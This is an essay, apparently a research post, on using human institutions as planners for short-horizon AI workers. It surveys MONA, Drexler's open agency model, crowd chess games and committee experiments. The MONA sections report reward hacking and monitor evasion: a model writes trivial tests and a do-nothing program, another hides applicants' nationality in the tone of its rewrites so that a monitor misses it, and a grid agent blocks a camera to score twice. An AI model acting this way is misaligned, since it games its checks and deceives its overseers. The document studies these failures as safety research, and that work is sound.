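# Human institutions as planners for AI workers

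## Short-horizon AI workers and the people who plan for them

In several proposals for making advanced AI safer, AI systems do the work, one short task at a time, and people decide which tasks to do, in what order and to what end. Here, a short-horizon AI worker is an AI system whose job is to complete one bounded task and which has no stake in what happens afterwards. The planner is the person or body that decides what the workers do. A subgoal is one bounded task that the planner hands over as a step in a longer plan.

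Short-horizon AI workers are attractive because a worker with no stake in the future has little reason to scheme about it. The drawback is that the whole system can pursue only strategies that its planner can think of, or at least recognise as good. This limit, the planning ceiling, may be quite low if the planner is one person. People have long planned in groups, though. Committees, markets, scientific communities and pooled forecasts all combine many people's judgments into one, and the result is sometimes better than anything the participants would have produced alone. Whether such institutions plan better than an individual, and whether they can do so fast enough to keep many AI workers busy, are empirical questions. There is evidence from chess, central banking, forecasting and mathematics.

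### Why train an AI to look one step ahead

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer lets a system act, scores its actions with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system to earn more of it. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Where it differs from what the developer wants, the system can learn to earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

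*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. A multi-step hack needs two or more actions, none of which earns the high score alone. Multi-step hacks are the worse problem because each action may look innocent and an early action can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

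The ordinary training objective explains where these strategies come from. At step i the system is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. Ordinary RL trains it to pick the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E( γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … )

Here r is the reward, E is the expected value over everything that may follow until the task ends, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. All the planning comes from the part in brackets, which makes training reinforce an action that earns nothing now but sets up a reward ten steps later, even if no human understands the connection.

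Myopic (short-sighted) training deletes that part and maximises r(sᵢ, aᵢ) alone, which is the same as setting γ to zero. Multi-step hacks lose their incentive, but so does every useful multi-step plan. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, puts foresight back by another route. The system maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is non-myopic approval: a reward that an overseer gives for a step because they expect it to help later, before anyone has seen the outcome. The long-range thinking now sits with the overseer, who in effect has become the planner.

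Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary RL has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, immediate reward and current approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer to approve a bad step. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may stumble on a multi-step hack or pursue one because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

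The experiments are small, but they show the mechanism at work. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps under ordinary RL, the model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA version sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. Both versions received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the program was also credited to the earlier step of writing the tests.

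A second experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewrite alone, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewrite, so an English applicant got a more negative one than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. The monitor almost never flagged a rewrite. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions.

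### How good the planner's foresight has to be

When the overseer supplies the foresight, the overseer's mistakes become the system's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues tested how much this matters in a toy world, a four-by-four grid where an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box drop in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

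The team simulated an overseer by computing how valuable each position would be to an agent that did the job properly, then adding random noise to those values. With exact values, an agent looking one step ahead did the job and left the camera alone. With noisier values, it failed more often and needed a longer horizon to do well, but a longer horizon also makes blocking the camera worthwhile. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent performed strongly and did not cheat. With no approval from the simulated overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, though it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval.

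This is mildly encouraging for human planners, whose judgments are also noisy. But the noise here was random and centred on the right answer, whereas people who misjudge a plan often misjudge it in the same direction. Mistakes in the grid also carried a small penalty, 0.01 for a wasted step compared with a reward of 1 for a box.

A follow-up suggests that MONA may do much worse with a realistic overseer than with a perfect one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid but replaced the exact approval values with ones that simple classifiers had learned from examples. In the original team's released data, ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, the agent again never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Training was very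 short (at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original) and most results came from a single run, so the low figure may be due as much to short training as to poor approval. An agent that fails this often also has few chances to cheat. Heath concludes that the open problem has moved from proving the idea to building approval with enough foresight to be useful.

Two theorems in the original paper define the planning ceiling more precisely. If the approval equals the true long-run value of each step under the best possible strategy, a MONA agent is optimal. If it equals the value of each step assuming an expert takes over afterward, the agent does at least as well as that expert, because it always takes the best next step given how the expert would continue. The ceiling is therefore a little above what the planner could do unaided. Judging a plan is also usually easier than inventing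 one, which helps.

It is not far above, however. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. AlphaGo could find Move 37 because it learned from winning and losing, and the rules of Go define winning perfectly. If its training had depended on experts approving each move in advance, they would have marked this one down, and the program would have learned not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues say that reaching such a move with MONA would be "difficult, if not impossible". They regard this as a tradeoff of the method. When a reward may be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery or a hack, and overseers cannot in general tell which.

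The team thought the method's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, reasoning that reward hacking could still be detected and fixed before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them. The method is mainly for later, more capable systems whose plans people can no longer check.

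### Institutions as the source of approval

The MONA objective doesn't require the overseer to be one person. Section 6.3 of the MONA paper lists ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less cautious one estimates how useful the step is, assuming the AI will carry on in some unspecified way, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice. The next delegates the prediction to something more powerful, and the paper's examples are institutions, namely a prediction market or a commissioned research team. This raises the limit on planning to whatever the market or team can understand. But the overseer then has the same problem as any employer who relies on a better-informed agent, since traders may correctly predict a high score without mentioning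 that it comes from cheating.

Further down the list, the overseer plays out the consequences, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the reward on the result, which removes most of the protection. When the team based approval in the loan task on a frozen copy of the model finishing the job, the hidden nationality signal came back. An institution that supplies approval must therefore judge plans on their merits, without waiting to see how the AI's own attempt turns out. This constraint is unusual because many institutions owe much of their skill to learning from results.

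Farquhar and colleagues note that developers can gather approval judgments offline during training, so these can come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, even if they take far longer than would be practical in real time. A body that directs workers on a live project needs judgments quickly enough to guide the work.

### Copying the division of labour in organisations

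MONA is a training method. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, starts instead from how a finished system should be organised. The picture he argues against is a single AI agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans, carries them out and reports on itself. In an open agency, separate components fill separate roles:

- Generative models, given a goal as a prompt, produce many competing plans, most of which go in the bin.
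- Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose one.
- Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, each with a budget and a schedule.
- Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

This division of roles deliberately resembles a large organisation. Building a factory or developing a drug already involves people who propose, people who decide, people who do the work and people who audit it, and Drexler thinks merging them into one opaque process would lose a lot and gain little. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. Safety is supposed to come from the structure, in which the planner does not act, the actor does not choose the goal, and the monitor has no incentive to favour either.

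Drexler restated the pattern in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published in his newsletter, AI Prospects. His explicit model is the kind of institution that puts spacecraft on the Moon although no single person understands the whole project. Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, summed up the essay as advice to think about the institutions needed to direct intelligence. In this scheme AI does much of the planning by drafting plans, and people choose between the drafts. This arrangement is looser than one in which people also write the plans, and it can therefore achieve more, since a committee may recognise a good plan that none of its members could have written.

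One concern is whether people can choose fast enough. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), an earlier report on the same theme, separates tactics from strategy. Tactical situations may demand responses at machine speed, but people could still make the strategic choices at a human pace, picking among excellent options that AI advisers prepare. One reader of the open agency post worried that this would be too slow to fend off a hostile AI or to fill the jobs that people want AI to do. Another replied that AI models could also do the evaluation, with perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computation, and the whole system would then run in real time. That would solve the speed problem, but people would no longer do most of the planning.

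The best-known objection to this family of ideas comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 2022 he argued that the 2019 version, which replaces the single agent with a collection of narrow AI services, avoids the hard problem without solving it. He wrote that either the separate services fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the entire alignment problem inside that component. He added that developers who do not split up their systems will reach dangerous capabilities first.

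Drexler's later writing partly answers these objections. He argues that components can have separate roles without being weak, and that strong components with opposed jobs (competitors, critics, monitors) would find it hard to collude. This seems a fair reply to the charge of weakness, but a less complete one to the charge that a strong component may be dangerous alone, and it does not address the race. MONA faces the same difficulty in another form, because each step has to be large enough to be useful and small enough that nothing terrible can happen within it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that for strongly superhuman systems this constraint may be tight, though how tight is uncertain.

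Soares's dilemma is easier to resolve if people do the planning. Humans then hold the long-range plan, so no AI system needs to, and the remaining difficulty is mostly the first horn, whether a system with human planners is good enough to matter. That depends on how well human institutions plan.

Leading AI agents in 2026 do much of their own planning. In May 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained a feature that plans a job automatically, distributes it among hundreds of parallel subagents (with a cap near 1,000) and verifies their output, according to the personal site jdinkla. People at AI companies still set the overall direction, but a human isn't needed to break a large software task into steps. Keeping people as the planners is therefore a design choice, and it has two drawbacks. The system will never find strategies that its human planners wouldn't think of, like AlphaGo's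 Move 37, and it will be slower. If a committee takes a week to settle a subgoal that its AI workers finish in an hour, the workers are idle more than 99% of the time.

### Better than whom?

Claims that a group "outperforms individuals" often mean very little, because individuals vary. Suppose five engineers estimate that a project will take 14, 19, 24, 27 and 31 weeks, an average of 23. The project takes 20 weeks, so the group is off by 3.

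A group's average estimate almost always beats its average member. In the example, the group's error is 3 weeks, while the five individual errors (6, 1, 4, 7 and 11 weeks) average 5.8. The members' average squared error exactly equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of their estimates (here, 44.6 = 9 + 35.6). By squared error, the group therefore beats its average member whenever the members disagree, even if all of them estimate badly. A study that reports only this comparison shows that its members disagreed, but not that the group estimated well.

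The best-member benchmark compares the group with its own strongest member. Here the group does not beat that member, because the engineer who said 19 was off by only one week. This test needs some caution, since someone in any group will be closest by luck. It is fair when the same person is best over many problems, or when the group could have known beforehand whom to trust.

A group can also be compared with the best person available, whether or not that person belongs to it. This is the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to convene a panel or call the leading expert, because a panel of good amateurs may outperform each of its members and still do worse than a professional.

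Finally, the equal-time benchmark gives one able person the same tools and total working time as the group. If five engineers spent an hour each, that person gets five hours, enough to look up similar projects and redo the estimate properly. When the main constraint is the deadline rather than the wage bill, it may be fairer to give the person the same elapsed time as the group. Either comparison shows how much the group loses to coordination, meaning the time and effort its members spend informing one another, agreeing and waiting instead of working on the problem. This is arguably the most important of the four benchmarks for directing AI workers, because the planner's time is the scarce input.

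### The arithmetic of many judges

Aggregation means turning many people's judgments into one, for example through a vote, an average or a price. Two short calculations show how much this can help and where it stops helping.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with eleven voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

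Going from 60% to 75% is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the group meets harder benchmarks. If a woman who is right 80% of the time replaces one of the eleven voters, and everyone has an equal vote, the majority is right about 79% of the time. She would do slightly better by ignoring her colleagues. It takes seventeen independent voters who are each right 60% of the time to match her, and if each costs as much per hour as she does, the group costs seventeen times as much per hour.

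Independence is the assumption that usually fails. Members of a committee read the same papers, trained in the same departments and listen to one another before they vote. Correlated error is the error they share as a result, and averaging cannot remove it. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, their errors have variance s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average is

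s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

As the group grows, the 1/n term shrinks and the other term grows towards r, so even an infinite crowd has an error variance of s²r. The average of m independent judges would have an error variance of s²/m, so the crowd is at most as accurate as 1/r independent judges. At r = 0.3, that is about 3.3 judges.

| Judges in the group | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
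|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

*Number of independent judges that would do as well as the group.*

Move 37 illustrates a correlation near 1 between overseers' errors. Top players shared an understanding of Go that didn't account for the move, so a vote by a hundred grandmasters on whether to approve it would probably have been no more useful than one grandmaster's judgment. A MONA agent makes this problem worse because it seeks out the actions with the highest approval, which will include those that all its overseers overrate for the same reason.

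The table suggests that anyone assembling a planning body should look for people who err differently before looking for more people. Cutting the correlation between members' errors from 0.3 to 0.1 raises a panel of eleven from the equivalent of 2.8 independent judges to 5.5. At a correlation of 0.3, no panel would reach 5.5, however large it was.

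## Chess crowds against world champions

Chess is a convenient test of group planning because the decisions in a long game make sense only as parts of a plan, both sides follow the same rules, and each game ends with a clear result. Several times since 1996, an internet crowd has played a world champion, choosing each of its moves by vote. The champion serves as the best person available, so these games directly test the crowd against one of the harder benchmarks.

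The first crowd did badly against Anatoly Karpov, who held one of two rival world titles. In August 1996 he played a game against anyone with an internet connection. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996) reported that participants had ten minutes to suggest a reply to each of his moves, and a computer played the most popular suggestion. On average, about 250 people voted on each move. The crowd resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours.

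Ten minutes is too short for a crowd to discuss anything. If the strong players split their votes between two good moves, a worse move can win with everyone else's support. A comic column in The Independent explained the World's fifth move this way as a joke, but the problem is real, and the strong players can prevent it only by agreeing on a move before they vote.

### Kasparov against the World, 1999

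Three years later Microsoft organised a much slower game. Garry Kasparov, widely regarded as the best player in the world, had the white pieces and moved every other day. His move appeared online at 3 p.m. Eastern time with recommendations from four advisers, voting closed at 9 the next morning, and the organisers announced the winning reply at 3 that afternoon (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the game's four months. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, according to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999).

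The advisers, known as coaches, were all teenagers. Étienne Bacrot, 16, had become a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) at 14, then a record. Florin Felecan, 19, was the highest-rated American under 21. Irina Krush, 15, was the US women's champion, and Elisabeth Pähtz, 14, played for the German women's team. All four were much weaker players than Kasparov. Anyone could also post analysis on a public forum, where abuse was common.

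At move 10, Krush proposed a queen move that nobody had played before. She had found it while looking at positions on a pocket chess set, and had written to Pähtz that she was going to propose it. The World played it, and Kasparov called it "a great move". The organisers then asked the coaches to stop coordinating with one another. From move 10 to move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches agreed on a different move.

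Krush wrote in *Kasparov Versus the World* that, as far as she could tell, she was the only coach who regularly read the forum. Her main tool was a public analysis tree. From the current position it branched into the moves the World might play, then Kasparov's possible replies, then the World's answers, with the best argument found so far on each branch. A tree suits chess because a move is only as good as the opponent's best reply, so one strong reply, found by anybody, is enough to rule out a move that hundreds of people like. The tree showed contributors which replies others had already found, so they could work on the gaps, and it showed voters why Krush preferred her move.

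Many of the best ideas came from other people. At move 15 she had planned to push a pawn, but the World played a rook move suggested by the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman. At move 16 Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won the official world championship during the game, e-mailed her and steered her towards a knight move she had not been considering closely. Two moves later he suggested a pawn advance that became her favourite move of the game. A forum poster who called himself Yasha came up with the idea for move 26.

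The most dramatic example came at move 35, when Kasparov moved his king into a corner, apparently away from the action. The move made all but one paragraph of the World's preparation useless. Ken Regan, a strong amateur and computer scientist, had e-mailed that paragraph the day before, building on a remark of Felecan's. It showed that a natural-looking pawn push would lose by force if the World played it on the move after next. When the time came, Bacrot and Felecan both recommended that push, and Pähtz recommended another losing move. Krush recommended a king move, the only one that didn't lose, and it won the vote by 37.69% to 37.11%. If the usual 5,000 people voted, the margin was about 30 votes.

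### How the World lost

By move 50 each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn for Kasparov and two for the World. The game was a draw with correct play, but the ending was extremely difficult and computers of the time were little help. *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges, gives a detailed account of what followed.

At move 51 Krush's recommendation lost a vote for the first time in about three months. She and most of the serious analysts wanted to move the king into the corner, but a pawn move narrowly won. A poster calling himself Jose Unodos then claimed to have stuffed the ballot and explained how. The organisers replied that this was impossible. Two moves later Martin Sims, a New Zealander, tried the method and by himself gave nearly 5% of the vote to a move that threw away the queen. Krush and colleagues note that this was more than the margin in the earlier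 vote. Nobody has established whether cheating decided the vote at move 51.

Move 52 showed an ordinary failure of communication. The forum needed about 36 hours to work out a new defence, while Krush was travelling home from a tournament in Armenia. Only one coach recommended the resulting king move, and two backed a different move. Danny King, the grandmaster who moderated the match and usually stayed neutral, opposed the forum's choice on a "gut feeling". The website of Khalifman's chess school, which many voters followed, was slow that day and still showed an outdated recommendation. The forum's move narrowly lost the vote. Krush complained that finding the best move and getting people to vote for it were "two different problems that must be solved every two days".

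Complete computer solutions of seven-piece endings, available since 2012, show that neither of those votes lost the game, since the World could still have drawn after both. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) nevertheless blames the mass of voters for ignoring the best advice at a key moment, after which Kasparov won.

The World made its losing mistake on move 54, when it followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn to free the queen. The other three coaches all suggested moves that would have drawn. Bacrot's move, putting the queen in the centre of the board, would have drawn fairly comfortably, while Felecan and Pähtz suggested a different queen move that would have drawn with difficulty. Krush's mistake was not easy to see, because the forced win was 83 moves long, according to Marko and Haworth.

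Analysts took a while to settle whether Krush's recommendation had lost the game. She wrote soon afterwards that it had, if either of the other moves could hold the draw. Regan at first believed that one of those moves also lost, but withdrew the claim in a notice on the front page of *Kasparov Versus the World* after a reader found a check he had overlooked.

The earlier votes are partly to blame, though less directly. After losing the vote on move 52, the analysts had to start again in a position they hadn't wanted, with two days per move. They reused the pawn sacrifice from the analysis of move 52 without noticing that it no longer worked with the king on a different square.

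An e-mail failure then kept Kasparov's 58th move from reaching Krush at the normal time, and she went to bed because she had school tests in the morning. She sent her recommendation the following afternoon, after the deadline, and the organisers never posted it. The voters chose, by 49% to 44%, a queen move that the forum already knew was losing. Krush's move also loses against perfect play, but it might have made a difference in practice, because the win was so hard to find that Kasparov's own published proof of it contained an error, which Regan discovered.

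In response, the angry voters chose by a huge margin to give away their queen. The organisers annulled the vote, citing the ballot-stuffing they had earlier called impossible, and played a sensible move instead. Three moves later, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

Marko and Haworth attribute most of the trouble to poor planning and communication. There were no substitutes for absent coaches and no official channel from the forum to the voters. The work was also exhausting. Many contributors analysed for several hours a day for weeks, and around move 35 Krush gave up on the forum for a couple of days because of the insults, until a petition brought her back. Towards the end, the organisers wanted to speed up the game by letting each side submit several moves at once. Krush threatened to leave, saying the team needed the time to coordinate and reach agreement.

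### Was the team stronger than its members?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about scientific collaboration, has argued that the World Team became stronger than any individual in it. He sees the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems that are far too hard for any one member. His claim measures the team against the best-member benchmark, and there are at least three more mundane explanations for how well the World played.

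One explanation is that a day per move helps any player. A player with a day can consult books and move the pieces around on a board, which cancels much of a champion's advantage in memory and calculation. This must account for much of the difference from 1996. But the other three coaches had the same slow schedule, and by move 36 all three were recommending moves that lose by force. They may well have spent less time on the game than Krush. Even so, it seems clear that a day per move was not enough by itself for a talented teenager to hold Kasparov for 50 moves.

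A second explanation is computer help, though any advantage it gave the World was probably small. The World used chess programs heavily, and some members pooled their machines to search further, but Kasparov had programs too, as well as human helpers. The programs of 1999 were also unreliable in the parts of the game that mattered most. When Krush tried several of them on the position at move 52, they tended to pick the inferior king move. She found her novelty at move 10 on a pocket chess set, and people came up with the best later ideas.

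The third is that Kasparov faced a small team with a large audience rather than a crowd. He thought he was really playing against Krush's management company, SmartChess, whose analysts worked with her throughout. There is good evidence for this. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations, and that the forum had 10 to 20 regular, respected analysts. By move 50, Krush was reading posts from fewer than a dozen people.

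The voting rule made it easy for such a small group to steer. A typical position offers around thirty legal moves, and careless voters scatter among them (on one occasion 2.4% of votes went to illegal moves), so a well-argued recommendation could win with 40% of the vote. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires voters who are right more often than not, and most of these voters surely weren't. The ordinary voters' main contribution was to judge whom to trust. They did this well for forty moves, siding with Krush at moves 18 and 26 against the other coaches' unanimous recommendations.

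This supports only a weaker form of Nielsen's claim. An open team of perhaps twenty people played the strong game, and it seems to have been better than Krush alone, since other people's ideas replaced hers on several critical moves. It is harder to say whether the team was better than Khalifman alone. The forum found a flaw in his school's analysis at move 19, and he was away for part of the game, but nobody knows how he would have done against Kasparov with the same time and no help. So the 1999 game probably meets the best-member benchmark, but it is rather weak evidence about "large groups".

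No one tested the equal-time benchmark either. If fifteen analysts each worked three hours a day for four months, they spent 5,400 hours in total, or about 87 hours per move, not counting the voters' time. No individual, however able, could fit 87 hours of analysis into the two days between moves. The team therefore had an advantage that one person could not match if the main constraint is the deadline, but its approach was expensive if the constraint is the cost of labour, and it still lost the game.

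### Anand and Carlsen

Later crowds were larger, with mixed results. Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that in 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat 68,969 players on Chess.com in only 24 moves. The crowd found a good new move in the opening, but its size and the advice of four official coaches, three of them international masters (the title below grandmaster), were evidently not enough to win. Anand had studied Kasparov's experience beforehand.

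The following year Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player and a five-time champion, could only draw against the crowd. Chess.com had predicted a comfortable win for him, NZCity reported. The game ran for 46 days, from 4 April to 20 May 2025, and was played as Freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess* that 143,000 players joined, cast 508,000 votes and posted more than 30,000 forum comments, with five coaches to guide them. On average, about 16,000 people voted on each move, or one player in nine.

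The crowd nearly lost the game on move 5, when 35% of the votes went to a bishop move that seemed to pin Carlsen's knight against his queen but actually lost a piece for nothing. The correct move won by only about 700 votes. The plurality rule gave much less protection here than in 1999 because the errors were correlated. Thousands of people chose the same bad move for the same reason, so their votes didn't scatter across different mistakes.

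Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, described the rescue under his username, Fischwitsch, in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*. The bishop move led the early voting until a burst of discussion turned the vote against it just in time. The margin at move 8 was about 600 votes, and Mattson half-seriously gives memes some of the credit. He urged the players to begin each turn by listing the moves they must avoid. Later the team also prepared replies to Carlsen's likely moves, so that its supporters could vote early and draw others to a sound choice.

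The crowd once overruled its advisers without harming its position. At move 12 the voters played a pawn advance that Mattson and the more active members had opposed for several turns. The team was demoralised. Carlsen was pleased at first, then realised that he had missed a follow-up that made the game level. This is weak evidence of collective wisdom, because by Mattson's account the voters simply wanted to attack the queen, the same sort of impulse that had almost lost them a piece at move 5.

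Engines are a bigger worry in 2025 than in 1999, because a program on an ordinary phone now plays far better than Carlsen. Chess.com's general fair-play rules forbid engine help in games between people, but nobody can supervise 143,000 voters at home. The vote at move 5 is some reassurance, because any engine would have instantly rejected the bishop move, so most voters were evidently not using one. A few influential posters could still have used engines later. The same doubt applies to some earlier crowd wins. The Chessgames archive's page for *The World* lists victories over three grandmasters between 2012 and 2014, when engines were already stronger than any human.

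| Match | Official coaches | Result for the crowd | Better than its best member? | As good as the champion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov, 1996 | None | Lost in 32 moves | No sign of it | No |
| Kasparov, 1999 | 4 | Lost in 62 moves | Probably | No, but close |
| Anand, 2024 | 4 | Lost in 24 moves | No sign of it | No |
| Carlsen, 2025 | 5 | Drew in 32 moves | Possibly | Yes, for one game |

One game is a small sample. Carlsen was also winning two other tournaments during the opening moves, and a draw is easier to get than a win. The 2024 and 2025 crowds were broadly similar, and it is hard to say why one lost and the other drew.

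### The coordinator as planner

Krush was useful to the World Team because she knew what everyone else had found, although Khalifman was a much stronger player and several other contributors were grandmasters. She decided which suggestions deserved more work, put the results in one place and turned them into a recommendation that strangers would vote for. If the World had a planner in 1999, it was Krush with her tree. The thousands of voters acted more like a board that nearly always approves the chief executive's proposals.

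This arrangement gets a lot out of a crowd while requiring very little of most members, but it has a single point of failure. When one e-mail went astray at move 58, nobody could take Krush's place. Move 54 is more worrying because everything worked as intended. The four coaches had reached their views separately, as a panel should, and three of them were right. But the voters had learned over forty moves to follow Krush, so they followed her when she was wrong, and it would have been hard for them to know better. As a coordinator earns trust by being right, the group's other opinions count for less.

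A crowd also needs to agree on what it wants. In 1999 Krush considered offering Kasparov a draw at move 51, but opinion on the forum was against it. In 2025, when a draw was available, players in the chat argued over whether to accept it or play on for the experience, The Independent reported. This is a small problem in chess because there are only three possible results and everyone ranks them in roughly the same order.

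The analysis tree would probably be less useful outside chess, because objections to most plans are harder to check. A refutation in chess is final because anyone can play through the moves and see that the pawn queens or the piece is lost. Krush could therefore take ideas from an anonymous poster without caring who he was, and the team could judge moves well before seeing Kasparov's reply, even at a pace of one decision a day, which would leave most AI workers idle. Someone who objects to a research plan or a change in interest rates can rarely prove the point in advance, so the people deciding have to weigh the objection partly by who is making it.

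## Committees that set interest rates and choose research

Most countries leave interest rates to a committee. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) reports that 79 of the 88 central banks in a 1999 survey had some form of committee for this. Such a committee is a kind of planner. A higher interest rate tends to lower inflation and raise unemployment, and a lower rate tends to do the reverse. Either change takes months to work, so the members have to act before they can see whether they are right.

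Panels that fund research or select papers also back plans in advance, but they learn how well they chose only years later, if ever. Researchers have run experiments on both kinds of committee, and the results are much more encouraging for those that set interest rates.

### The same students, alone and in fives

The economist Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and left with the impression that committees are slow and tend towards compromise. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* by having students, mostly from Princeton, make the same decisions alone and in groups of five.

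In the first experiment, 100 students drew balls from an electronic urn that started half red and half blue. At a random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which colour it was. A correct answer earned 60 points on top of a fixed 40. Students lost one point for each draw between the change and their answer, and faced a similar penalty for answering before the change.

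Groups averaged 86.8 points and individuals 83.7. Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Blinder and Morgan calculate that even perfect play could not average more than 89.25 points, so the groups closed more than half of the gap between the individuals' average and that maximum.

Five independent judges would have done better still. If five voters are each right 84.3% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time, by Condorcet's theorem. The students in a group did not err independently because they all watched the same draws, so an unlucky run of red balls from a mostly blue urn misled the whole group.

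In the second experiment, students who had taken a macroeconomics course ran a simulated economy for 20 "quarters". They had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% by moving the interest rate. Each quarter, they lost one point for every tenth of a percentage point that either measure was off target, and ten points if they changed the rate. Sometime in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently, and the students had to notice this despite random noise and respond.

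Groups again outscored individuals, by 88.3 points to 85.3. Their first move was in the right direction 90.5% of the time, against 84.3% for individuals. Groups also had fewer very low scores, and the standard deviation of their scores was less than half that of individuals. Students who returned to playing alone after playing in a group scored about 3% higher than before. Their scores hadn't improved over their first ten rounds alone, so they had evidently learned something from the others.

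Whether the rules required a majority or a unanimous vote made almost no difference. Once three or four students agreed, the rest nearly always joined them immediately.

### What "no slower" means

Blinder and Morgan expected groups to be slower than individuals, and were surprised to find that they weren't. They measured speed by how much evidence arrived before a decision. In the urn game, groups answered an average of 6.60 draws after the change and individuals 6.40, a difference well within chance. In the interest-rate game, groups reacted after 2.30 quarters and individuals after 2.45. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the decisions, but they say in a footnote that they are "quite certain" groups took longer by the clock.

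It makes sense to measure a central bank committee's speed by how much evidence it needs before deciding, because new figures on prices and jobs arrive only every few weeks and it hardly matters whether the meeting about them lasts two hours or six. Someone directing AI workers is in nearly the opposite position, because evidence arrives as fast as the workers finish their tasks and human hours are scarce. We can therefore learn very little about whether a committee could keep up with AI workers from the finding that groups are no slower by that measure.

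A committee also uses people who could be working elsewhere. Five students working separately could steer five economies and average 85.3 on each, while the same five working together could steer one and average 88.3. Putting all five on one economy makes sense only if a mistake there would be serious enough to justify leaving the other four unattended.

### Did the groups beat their best members?

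Blinder and Morgan tried to predict each group's results from its members' individual results, using the average, the median and the best member. None of these worked well. In the interest-rate game, the members' average score when playing alone was almost unrelated to their score together. Blinder and Morgan conclude that a group is different from the sum of its members and generally better.

This conclusion seems a little strong. Each experiment had only 20 groups, and their scores were close together, so there wasn't much variation to explain. The urn game also had hardly any clear best players, since only four of the 100 students stood out statistically from their group, about as many as luck would produce. The interest-rate game had 15. And a group that doesn't follow its best member can do either better or worse than that member. Blinder and Morgan do not report which happened, so their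 results don't show whether groups outperform their best members.

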